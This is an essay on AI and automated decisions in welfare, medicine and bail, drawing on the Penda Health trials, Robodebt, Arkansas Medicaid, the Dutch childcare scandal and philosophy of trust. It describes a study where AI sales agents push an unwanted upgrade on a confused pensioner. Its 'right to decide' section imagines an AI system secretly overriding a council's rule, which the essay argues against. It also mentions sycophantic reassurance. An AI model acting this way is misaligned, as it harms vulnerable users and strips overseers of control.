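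*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested models on 56 values in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as health or work. Each model first stated whether it agreed with a value. In a separate task, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. For health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it. In the dataset, one action that expresses social power is deciding which health care provider one's family will visit and making sure everyone complies.

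GPT-4o-mini did best on the paper's main score, with 0.56, where 1 means that a model's statements and actions match perfectly. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18. The score exaggerates the mismatch because it gives heavy weight to the minority of values that a model rejects. When every case counts equally, GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions disagreed only about 15 percent of the time. Several models did worse in African and Asian settings, which is more worrying. Llama scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

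Choosing between written descriptions of actions is closer to giving advice than to acting. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine leading models simulated jobs where they could act through a software tool. In one, the model plays a technical support agent instructed to recommend an upgrade to customers whose plan does not meet their needs. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already refused the upgrade because of the cost. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension. They worded each version five ways without changing the facts, and ran every combination 100 times.

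Across the three jobs tested, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three.

That figure is the largest shift they found, not a typical one, and they deliberately chose dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. They also didn't compare the agents with people, whose decisions change with wording too. So their conclusion that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents seems too strong. But the elderly customer has reason to object if the agent's decision to sell her something depends on the wording of instructions she will never see.

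None of these experiments settles the dispute about caring. The models did not behave as if they were pursuing hidden aims, but they also did not reliably apply what they knew. People show the same gap between professed values and conduct, which is one reason hospitals check what nurses do as well as asking about their values at interview. Offices could likewise check what models do as well as asking about their values.

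### When patients ask a model themselves

A model that always tried to help would still depend on people to tell it what was wrong. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes how Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. When three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in about 95 percent of cases, but chose the right next step, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor, only about 56 percent of the time on average.

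The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Some consulted one of the models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Those who consulted a model identified relevant conditions in under 35 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in under 45 percent. They did no better than those who used their usual methods.

In a sample of the conversations, the researchers found failures by both the people and the models. People often left out important symptoms, although the scenario had given them the details. The models sometimes gave wrong or misleading answers, and small differences in wording could change their advice. For example, two people described symptoms of the same bleed on the brain. The model told the one who mentioned the worst headache ever to go to hospital, but advised the one who called the headache terrible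 to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model named the right condition, people did not always include it in their final answer. The model had often made other suggestions too, and people had no good way to tell which was right.

People acting out a scenario may behave differently from people in pain. A real patient can check whether her neck is stiff, and has a stronger reason to be thorough. She may also be frightened and hoping to hear that it's nothing serious, and a sycophantic model might tell her so.

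All three models are now old. Newer ones know more medicine, but that alone is unlikely to close most of the gap, because the old models already identified the condition nearly every time they had the facts. Models that ask better questions might close it. A doctor who hears "terrible headache", for example, will ask how suddenly it began.

Newer evidence suggests that models still interview patients less well than clinicians. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 human experts in simulated psychiatric encounters. On measures of objective clinical competence, the trainees scored on average 27 percentage points higher than the strongest specialised medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. The best models matched or beat the experts on diagnostic rigour, treatment choice and expressed empathy, scoring 2.16 on empathy against the experts'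 1.22. The experts scored higher on interviewing, 4.25 against 3.72, because they gathered information more efficiently. Their questions therefore seem more likely to bring out a symptom the patient has forgotten to mention.

### When a model advises the clinician

A model may be more useful to someone who already knows which facts matter. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, most patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. A green light means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow one means there is advice the officer can choose to read. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes the decision.

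*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who graded records of the visits found that officers with the tool made 32 percent fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. That is roughly one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits with the tool, and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that officers without the tool made diagnostic errors in about a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half.

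OpenAI developed the model and was Penda's partner in the study. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten of the others worked for Penda. The doctors who graded the visits were independent, but they judged the written record. If the tool reminds an officer to write down a symptom, the record improves whether or not the patient gets better care. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, also graded the visits, and its grades showed larger improvements than the doctors' did, which is a good reason not to rely on a model to judge such a tool.

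Getting officers to use the advice took a lot of work. An earlier version ran only when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda also tried running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Speed mattered so much that Penda preferred GPT-4o to reasoning models, which may handle difficult health questions better but take longer to answer.

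Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that even with the later version, officers at first ignored more than 35 percent of critical warnings. Managers responded by coaching them and tracking the warnings they ignored. Two patients died during the study who might have lived if officers had followed the tool's warnings. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time with each patient, which a more crowded clinic might not be able to do.

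The officers also seem to have learned from the tool. During the study, the share of visits in which their first notes triggered a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent.

### Whether the patients got better

It is less clear whether this improved patients' health. Korom and colleagues found that, in follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

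A later trial at 16 Penda clinics measured patients' outcomes directly. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials to do this for generative AI. According to the trial's report, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures, such as deaths or unresolved symptoms, over 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose officer did not.

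After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That description does not show that there were 102 failures with the tool and 94 without it. Adjustment is reasonable because two groups of about 50 officers can easily differ by chance, but an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence that patients benefited.

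The trial is also only weak evidence that the tool did not help patients. At a failure rate of 2 percent, each group of about 4,650 patients would have about 93 failures. Chance would often make the two groups differ by a dozen or more, so the trial could easily have missed the benefit of a tool that prevented one failure in ten. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial report concludes that any benefit is probably modest. But the tool cost only 4 cents per patient, and six Kenyan doctors who graded the notes judged that it had led to better diagnoses and treatment plans.

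A two-week count of failures can also miss some of the people who benefit most. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WEMU about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold and would have sent him home, but a yellow warning prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and a trial like Penda's might have counted his treatment as a success.

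## What happened when automated systems decided who gets help?

Penda's clinical officers could overrule AI Consult, and a patient who was still ill could come back. Several governments have automated decisions about welfare and care with much weaker safeguards. In Australia, Arkansas and the Netherlands, this did serious harm, as courts or official inquiries have documented. Australia and Arkansas applied fixed rules, while the Dutch tax authority combined a statistical risk score with a very harsh reading of the law. None of the three used a language model. Automation has also worked well in some cases, including an emergency cash programme in Togo.

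### A year's income divided by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, a system later known as Robodebt checked the income people had reported against tax records. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains that the system averaged the income in the tax record over a period and treated the average as what the person had earned in each fortnight.

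Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits from January to June, the second half of the tax year, and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

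Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) If she earned A$1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to only A$100. The system would therefore claim back A$450 as a debt for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she was entitled to the full A$7,150 she received.

The mistake is using a correct annual total to work out what someone earned each fortnight. Because people claim benefits when they are earning little, averaging tends to assign income from the months when they worked to the months when they needed help. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It was particularly unsuitable for students, because the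 academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

People had to explain any discrepancy, and if they did not supply enough information, the government declared a debt. It could then deduct money from their future benefits, take their tax refunds or recover money from their bank accounts. The scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before.

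The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The court also referred to many documented cases of deaths connected with a Robodebt claim. In June 2026 it approved a new settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements.

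The department had proposed the scheme to save money, and the minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The government continued the scheme despite legal advice that debts based only on averaging were unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting such debts. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending the same kind of demand to others. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month a class action began.

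### Fewer hours for the same disability

Bradley Ledgerwood, who lives in rural Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and relies on his parents to help him eat, dress and move. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, used to pay for 56 hours of this care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. In 2016 the state began to calculate the hours with an algorithm, and Ledgerwood's fell to 32, although his condition had not changed (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*).

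A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire. About 60 of the answers fed into a kind of flowchart, which put each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item could remove dozens of hours a month. On a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee.

The software also contained mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the company that installed it had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Nobody noticed until a court case, when Brant Fries, who had led the design of the original algorithm, worked through the assessment of Ethel Jacobs, an elderly plaintiff, and got a different result from the one she had received. Fries later estimated that leaving out diabetes had affected about 19 percent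 of beneficiaries, though he considered the choice between the two versions a close call and would not describe it as an error.

Other plaintiffs said in the state courts that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*). The consequences described in the case included going without food, lying in soiled clothing and a greater risk of falling (Midpage, 2017). According to the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. State officials replied that many others had gained hours and that the nurses' old system had been open to favouritism. Neither side produced figures showing whose hours now matched their needs more closely.

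Lawyers stopped the algorithm on procedural grounds. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the state had given Jacobs inadequate notice, so the state rewrote its notices and brought the algorithm back. In May 2018, a state court barred the algorithm for everyone because the state had not told the public clearly enough what it was about to change. The Arkansas Department of Human Services could have used it again after announcing it properly.

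Arkansas could not go back to letting nurses set the hours. The federal Medicaid agency had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official then told the state in writing that it could not use nurses' discretion instead.

Arkansas adopted a different system in 2019, which the same lawyer says found 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. The plaintiffs in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, alleged that the state's computers were set to end or reduce a person's care by the tenth day after a notice went out. Anyone who appealed in time had a right to keep the care until a hearing. But to continue it, several offices had to fill in forms and enter information by hand, which took at least three working days, and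 nobody checked that they had all done so. The plaintiffs said about 30 people had lost care this way. The court refused to dismiss the case, but had not yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

### Repaying everything

The Dutch government pays working parents an advance towards childcare and later recovers any money they were not entitled to. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

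The tax authority did more of the damage in the next step, when it treated a parent who could not prove her full contribution as entitled to nothing and demanded the whole allowance back. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the state pays €9,000 and the mother must pay €1,000, but she can prove only €700 of her payments. A proportionate rule would count €9,700 of the cost as proven and pay 90 percent of that, or €8,730, so she would owe €270. Under the tax authority's rule, she would owe €9,000.

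The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of them on low incomes or from immigrant families. Some lost their homes because of debts of this size. The score flagged only some of these parents; investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childcare agency they suspected of fraud. In those cases the system failed to determine even whether a family had done anything wrong.

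The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and only decided in October 2019 that the law allowed smaller repayments. Meanwhile, reporters, a few members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents had exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all played a part and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

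### Would better judgment have prevented this?

If each agency had been able to assess people's circumstances without error, but nothing else had changed, the false debts in Australia would have disappeared, because the agency would have known that the woman earned nothing after December. The government would presumably have recovered much less money than it hoped.

In the Netherlands, the judge would not have used nationality as a sign of risk, and would have cleared the parents investigators wrongly suspected. But it would also have correctly identified the mother who could not prove €300 of her contribution, and the authority would still have demanded €9,000 from her.

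In Arkansas, the judge would have known that an amputee needs help and put everyone in the right tier, but the state would still have chosen how many hours each tier received. Vincent Mor, a health policy researcher at Brown University, said the amount of care was as much a political matter as an administrative one.

Ignorance does not fully explain what happened, because people had already pointed out some of the faults. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017, when he found it hard to believe the government was doing it. That same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

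These cases suggest that an agency can ignore accurate information about people's needs when it has a savings target or a rigid rule to follow. They are weaker evidence that machines cannot understand those needs, since Robodebt, for example, was not designed to understand them.

### Emergency cash in Togo

When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government wanted to send money to people who had lost their income. It had no reliable national register of who was poor, and surveying people house to house would have been slow and risky. For the rural part of its Novissi programme, it worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly. Satellite images and survey data helped them identify the poorest areas. A model then used mobile phone records to estimate who was poorest within those areas, and people who qualified received the money by phone.

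Aiken and co-authors tested the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). To train the model, they surveyed thousands of phone users about their living conditions and learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty. They could then compare the model's selections with survey measures of poverty. By contrast, the cost-prediction algorithm in American hospitals had seemed accurate because its developer checked it only against cost.

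Researchers found that the phone method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the government's main alternative, which was to give money to everyone in certain places or occupations. If that alternative missed 500 of the 1,000 poorest people, the phone method would miss between 395 and 480. The phone method wrongly left out 9 to 35 percent more poor people than a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register.

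This is a real but modest success. Phone records measure poverty only indirectly, and in the example the method still misses at least 395 people. People without a phone, who are often among the poorest, could not qualify. A widow who lends her phone to a nephew with a small business might look better off than she is, and she would have no practical way to find out why the payment never came. Phone records also reveal whom people call and where they go, so a government that holds them could use them for other purposes. If people learned which patterns the model used, some would change how they used their phones, making the model less accurate over time.

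The programme's mistakes were also less dangerous than Robodebt's. A family that Novissi missed remained in need, which is a serious failure, but the family kept what it already had and nobody accused it of fraud. Ledgerwood, by contrast, had organised his life around 56 hours of care, and the woman in the Robodebt example had spent her benefits on rent. An error rate that is acceptable when giving out new money quickly could be far too high when taking support away.

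### Bail in New York

After an arrest, a judge in New York City decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) describes a model trained on several years of these cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. The researchers simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. In the simulation, the city could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

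In the main result, "crime" means missing a court date, because state law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers also found reductions in other outcomes, including violent crime. They reported that the model could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities among the people jailed.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man because of something in his manner, and such men may be riskier than their records suggest. The researchers therefore compared strict and lenient judges, whose cases were similar because they were assigned roughly at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can use the model to pick 10 of them to jail, then compare the other 80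 with the 80 the strict judge released. The model also did better in comparisons like this, which don't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

But this is a simulation, and judges do not have to follow a score. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly after Kentucky made risk assessments a mandatory part of bail decisions, and that the increase faded as judges went back to their old habits.

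A more basic objection is that the model predicts who will miss court but not why. Some defendants flee, but others forget the date or can't find anyone to look after their children. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in *Science* in 2020 that text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21 percent among New Yorkers summoned for minor offences. Their study covered less serious cases than the bail study did, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but it suggests that some people whom a model ranks as risky need a reminder more than detention.

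### How much officials differ

The bail study is probably the best evidence that human officials do worse than automated systems. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those they released failed to return to court. A second model predicted what judges would decide. Following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions, which suggests that judges often depart from their usual standards for reasons that do not improve the results.

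Officials can differ enormously in their decisions. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared judges in American immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 88 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 5 percent. If their cases were alike, the two judges would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 applicants. Applicants could not tell from their own circumstances which decision to expect.

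Disability decisions vary too, with some examiners of federal claims approving far more applicants than others. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used this variation in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* to estimate that for about 23 percent of applicants, receiving benefits could depend on which examiner got the file.

Some officials are more consistent. A statistical model could closely predict how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned housing. None of these studies shows which official was right when two disagreed, and the more generous examiner may be seeing needs that the other overlooks.

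The evidence therefore supports part of the reply. A disabled applicant whose income depends on which examiner reads her file has little reason to prefer human judgment for its own sake. A well-tested score could make the decision fairer, especially as a second opinion that prompts an examiner to review her file again.

But people designed and defended all three failed systems, so the failures don't offer a clear comparison between officials and machines. Automation extended the reach of one bad decision, because the software applied averaging to everyone whose records showed a discrepancy. It also made it harder for front-line staff to object. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the Arkansas cases, said nurses there told people that the computer had made the decision and they had not.

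### If a language model had read the file

A current language model would probably catch some of these errors. Given the woman's whole file, including a letter about her dismissal in December, it could detect that her income had stopped. It would not treat an amputee's lack of foot problems as a sign that the person needed less help. It could also request a missing payslip, whereas the Australian system left people to work out what evidence they needed.

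These advantages depend on what data the agency gives the model and what it allows the model to do. An agency that gives it only annual income and asks it to list likely overpayments recreates much of Robodebt. The model's output might include a warning that annual figures cannot show what someone earned in March, but the agency could ignore it, just as the government continued Robodebt after its own lawyers and several tribunals had raised objections.

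Using language models would make automated decisions even more opaque. The Arkansas algorithm took up about 20 pages on paper, and its designer could work through one woman's case by hand and find the mistake. Nobody can do that with the billions of parameters in a language model. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It would help if an agency published the instructions it gives a language model and its test results, but neither would show how the model reached a particular decision.

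The burden of appeal would also remain. At one point before the federal ruling in Arkansas, 196 people had appealed against their cuts and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. People who have just lost half their care can't easily investigate software. A language model could help them by explaining a notice in plain words, finding the relevant rule and drafting the appeal. Whether that made the process fairer would depend on who read the appeal and whether care continued until it was decided.

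Some of the Royal Commission's other recommendations apply to any kind of system. It proposed a clear route for people to seek review and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies consult front-line staff before starting a new programme and give them a way to report problems. The agency marks the files of vulnerable people, and the commission said that these markers should never expire automatically and that staff should contact the person before removing one. Even a model that reads the whole file could miss that someone is at risk of suicide if the marker has lapsed.

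### Automated decisions now

Governments are extending automation despite this record. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services within two years on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. New Zealand passed a law on automated welfare decisions that year. The share of services a country automates is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake could do, because renewing a licence and stopping someone's benefits both count as government services.

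About 3 million elderly and disabled people in the United States get care at home through public programmes, and private contractors design many of the algorithms that determine who qualifies, according to WBUR's *States use algorithms to determine who gets at-home care through Medicaid* (2025). *Calculated Need*, a report by Osman, Paul and Weil for the advocacy group Upturn, found that every state uses automated tools in this decision. Federal law generally limits the care to people who would otherwise need a nursing home or similar institution, but each state defines that need for itself, so someone who qualifies in New Jersey might lose her care by moving to Washington, DC.

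Osman and colleagues conclude that the tools do not measure need at all and serve to control budgets. The differences between states are strong evidence that the cut-offs are political choices, but they do not show that the questionnaires contain no information about need. In any reasonable system, a person who cannot get out of bed unaided will score higher than one who can. Osman and colleagues would replace the tools with universal home care, which would give everyone a right to help. Someone would still have to decide how many hours each person receives, and a state with too few carers would face much the same conflict as Arkansas.

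Some failures are much simpler. Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for elderly and disabled people with very little money, has long had an asset limit of $2,000 for a single person. Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* describes a computer system that checked people's assets immediately after paying them. Someone with $1,500 in the bank who received a $900 benefit payment would appear to have $2,400 and could lose the benefit. The error ended people's benefits for years, and a legal aid group had to sue the agency to get it addressed.

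## Is accurate judgment enough to justify trust?

An opinion piece in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, describes a hypothetical caseworker whose computer recommends a decision on every request. Accepting a recommendation takes seconds, while overriding one means questioning the reasoning and taking responsibility for a different decision. Over time she reads the notes less closely. One day the system recommends refusing someone who missed a deadline while in hospital, and she accepts the recommendation as usual.

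Suppose a woman renewing a disability benefit has 30 days to return a form and spends all of them in hospital with pneumonia. A program that enforces the deadline has applied the rule correctly, but most people would think the benefits office had treated her badly.

The woman may have been refused payment simply because someone judged badly. The rule should have had an exception for serious illness, and a good official would have looked for a way round it. If so, she needs a better rule or a better judge, and a system that judged needs as well as the best official in the country would have paid her. Many philosophers and lawyers think the office would owe her more than an accurate judgment of her needs.

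### Goodwill

In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their goodwill. For example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier thinks that when you trust someone, you accept that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, but you don't expect them to. She adds in her later lectures, *Trust*, that trust also includes a belief in the other person's competence.

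On this account, the claimant can't trust the software, however competent it is. A caseworker who reads about the pneumonia and refuses her claim out of indifference has let her down, but a program that produces the same refusal has only disappointed her, as a broken alarm clock might. Alberto Giubilini, on an Oxford ethics blog, borrows Richard Holton's example of a climber who can grab either a rope or a companion's hand. The climber can calculate whether the rope will hold but not whether his companion will be willing to make the effort, so taking the hand involves trust.

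Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, critics of this requirement object that we trust strangers without assuming they have goodwill toward us. Some accounts require no such motive and treat trust as a judgment that relying on someone carries little risk, which would allow us to trust an accurate AI system. Others replace goodwill with a commitment to moral standards. This requirement suits a benefits office better, since a claimant hardly expects her caseworker to be fond of her but does expect the caseworker to take the job seriously.

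The agency can have that commitment even if its software does not. *Public Trust* (2013) points out that people trust institutions and those who hold important roles in them, as well as other individuals. A passenger can trust an airline to maintain its autopilot without trusting the autopilot. Likewise, the claimant might trust the agency to test its software on people in unusual circumstances and to correct its mistakes, though Australians had little reason for such trust under Robodebt. The software's lack of goodwill therefore doesn't rule out using it, but makes the conduct of the people in charge more important.

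How much evidence someone needs before she trusts a system also depends on what she could lose. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023), argue that people with money and stability can more easily take the risk of trusting AI. A claimant with savings can wait six weeks for the office to correct an error, but one without savings may lose her home in that time. Even if both know the system's error rate, it may be reasonable for only one of them to trust it.

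### Reasons and a chance to object

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power instead of trust. He argues that anyone who governs other people must be able to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. Judging people's needs well bears mainly on what the power is used for. Using power in the right way also requires publicly known rules, consistent treatment, and a chance for anyone who faces a decision against them to see the evidence and answer it.

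That chance is valuable when the office is missing a fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness, notes that automation often limits people to evidence that fits a field created in advance. If the form has no space for a hospital stay, even an excellent judge of needs can't take it into account. But the best official would ask why the form was late, and so would an equally good system, so in this version of the case hearing from the claimant is part of judging accurately.

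It is harder to say what the office owes a claimant who has nothing to add. Suppose the woman came home after three days, had no further problems and simply forgot the form, and the best official would also have refused her. Would she have grounds for complaint if nobody could explain how the system reached its decision?

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) give a reason to think accurate judgment is not enough. A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she openly admits it, and presumably even if the coin gives the right answer. They say she has not shown him *due consideration*, which requires a procedure that responds to the claims he has on it. An agency that can't find out which rules its software follows has difficulty meeting this duty. They imagine a court system that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely likely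 to reoffend. The name is so rare that the rule barely affects overall accuracy, but the few people called Aloysius have a serious complaint.

Human minds are opaque too, but the textbook chapter argues that requiring reasons from software is not a double standard, because software usually replaces offices, not individual minds. Offices require officials to give reasons because people are inscrutable and biased. An official's written reasons may not describe what went on in her head, but a tribunal can check them. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) does defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should be more transparent than people.

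*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes this argument. It argues that opacity undermines legitimate government only by leading to violations of people's rights and of duties owed to them, and that algorithms don't seem to have duties in the relevant sense. That may be true of algorithms, but the agency that uses one still has duties.

An explanation can be true but unhelpful. For example, telling a woman "We would have renewed your benefit if your form had arrived by 30 June" doesn't help her if she was in hospital until July. In *Beyond Transparency*, political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that neither such "what if" explanations nor transparency about the system frees citizens from depending on others in troubling ways. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power.

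Lazar also thinks agencies owe explanations mainly to the political community. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen that they are using their power properly. On his view, a claimant who got the right answer from an improper process often has no complaint of her own, although her fellow citizens do. This gives the forgetful claimant less than Grant and colleagues would. But it suggests that reasons matter beyond a single case, because a town can't change a rule about hospital stays if nobody knows it exists.

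### Someone who can put it right

The National's piece argues that people want to know who made a decision and whom they can ask to reconsider it, and that nobody can hold a system responsible. The textbook chapter adds that software can make a decision seem to come from no one. It gives the example of British courts, which convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of faulty software.

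Naming a responsible official won't help much if she can't change anything. A caseworker who takes the blame for software she has no power to correct is a scapegoat, and the claimant still has no money. The claimant needs somebody who can restore her payments that week, and the public needs somebody who must answer for repeated mistakes. Both are possible even if no person made the original decision, just as a water company is responsible for its pipes even though no employee decides which one will burst.

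### The right to decide

Claimants' needs conflict when an office sets a deadline. A strict deadline lets the office pay punctual claimants sooner, because staff spend less time chasing late forms, while a lenient one protects people who fall ill. Suppose an elected council debates this and chooses a strict deadline, with an exception only for bereavement. An AI system that understands needs better than any councillor then concludes that serious illness should count too, and quietly starts paying late claimants who were in hospital.

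The woman gets her money, but the system has done something nobody authorised. Baier compares such overreach to a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. His intentions are good, but the parents didn't entrust him with the decor. Lazar likewise denies that competence gives anyone a right to govern. The people being governed must grant that right, and they must be able to know about it and withdraw it. He imagines a town that secretly picks a hundred litter constables at random and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you can't tell her from any other stranger, so the town has failed to give her authority over you.

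Some philosophers hold that using power wisely is enough to justify it. This is plausible in an emergency, since a bystander who knows how to restart a heart doesn't need a vote before acting, and the case of a sick woman about to lose her home is close to an emergency. But the council is also subject to the system's other decisions, and a system that can overrule it for a good reason can later do so for a bad one. And when several rules are defensible, people are bound by the one adopted because they had a fair say in choosing it, not because of anyone's greater insight.

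This argument still allows many uses of machines. A council can authorise a system to apply its rule, or even to make exceptions within published limits, just as it authorises caseworkers.

### The cost of refusing a better system

Suppose officials handle 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuse 4,000 people, while an AI system would wrongly refuse 2,000. Keeping the officials means that 2,000 more people a year go without money they need. Their hardship matters as much as that of the woman in hospital, although nobody can say in advance who they are. It would be hard to justify it to them on the grounds that a person should make the decision.

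Human institutions also often fail to provide what critics say machines lack, such as goodwill or a hearing. A caseworker who clicks "accept" without reading provides neither. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and AI. Judges claim to consider many factors when they set bail, but one study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment on bail decisions, a simple rule with only two factors best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided. The reasons a court gives may therefore differ from the judge's actual reasons.

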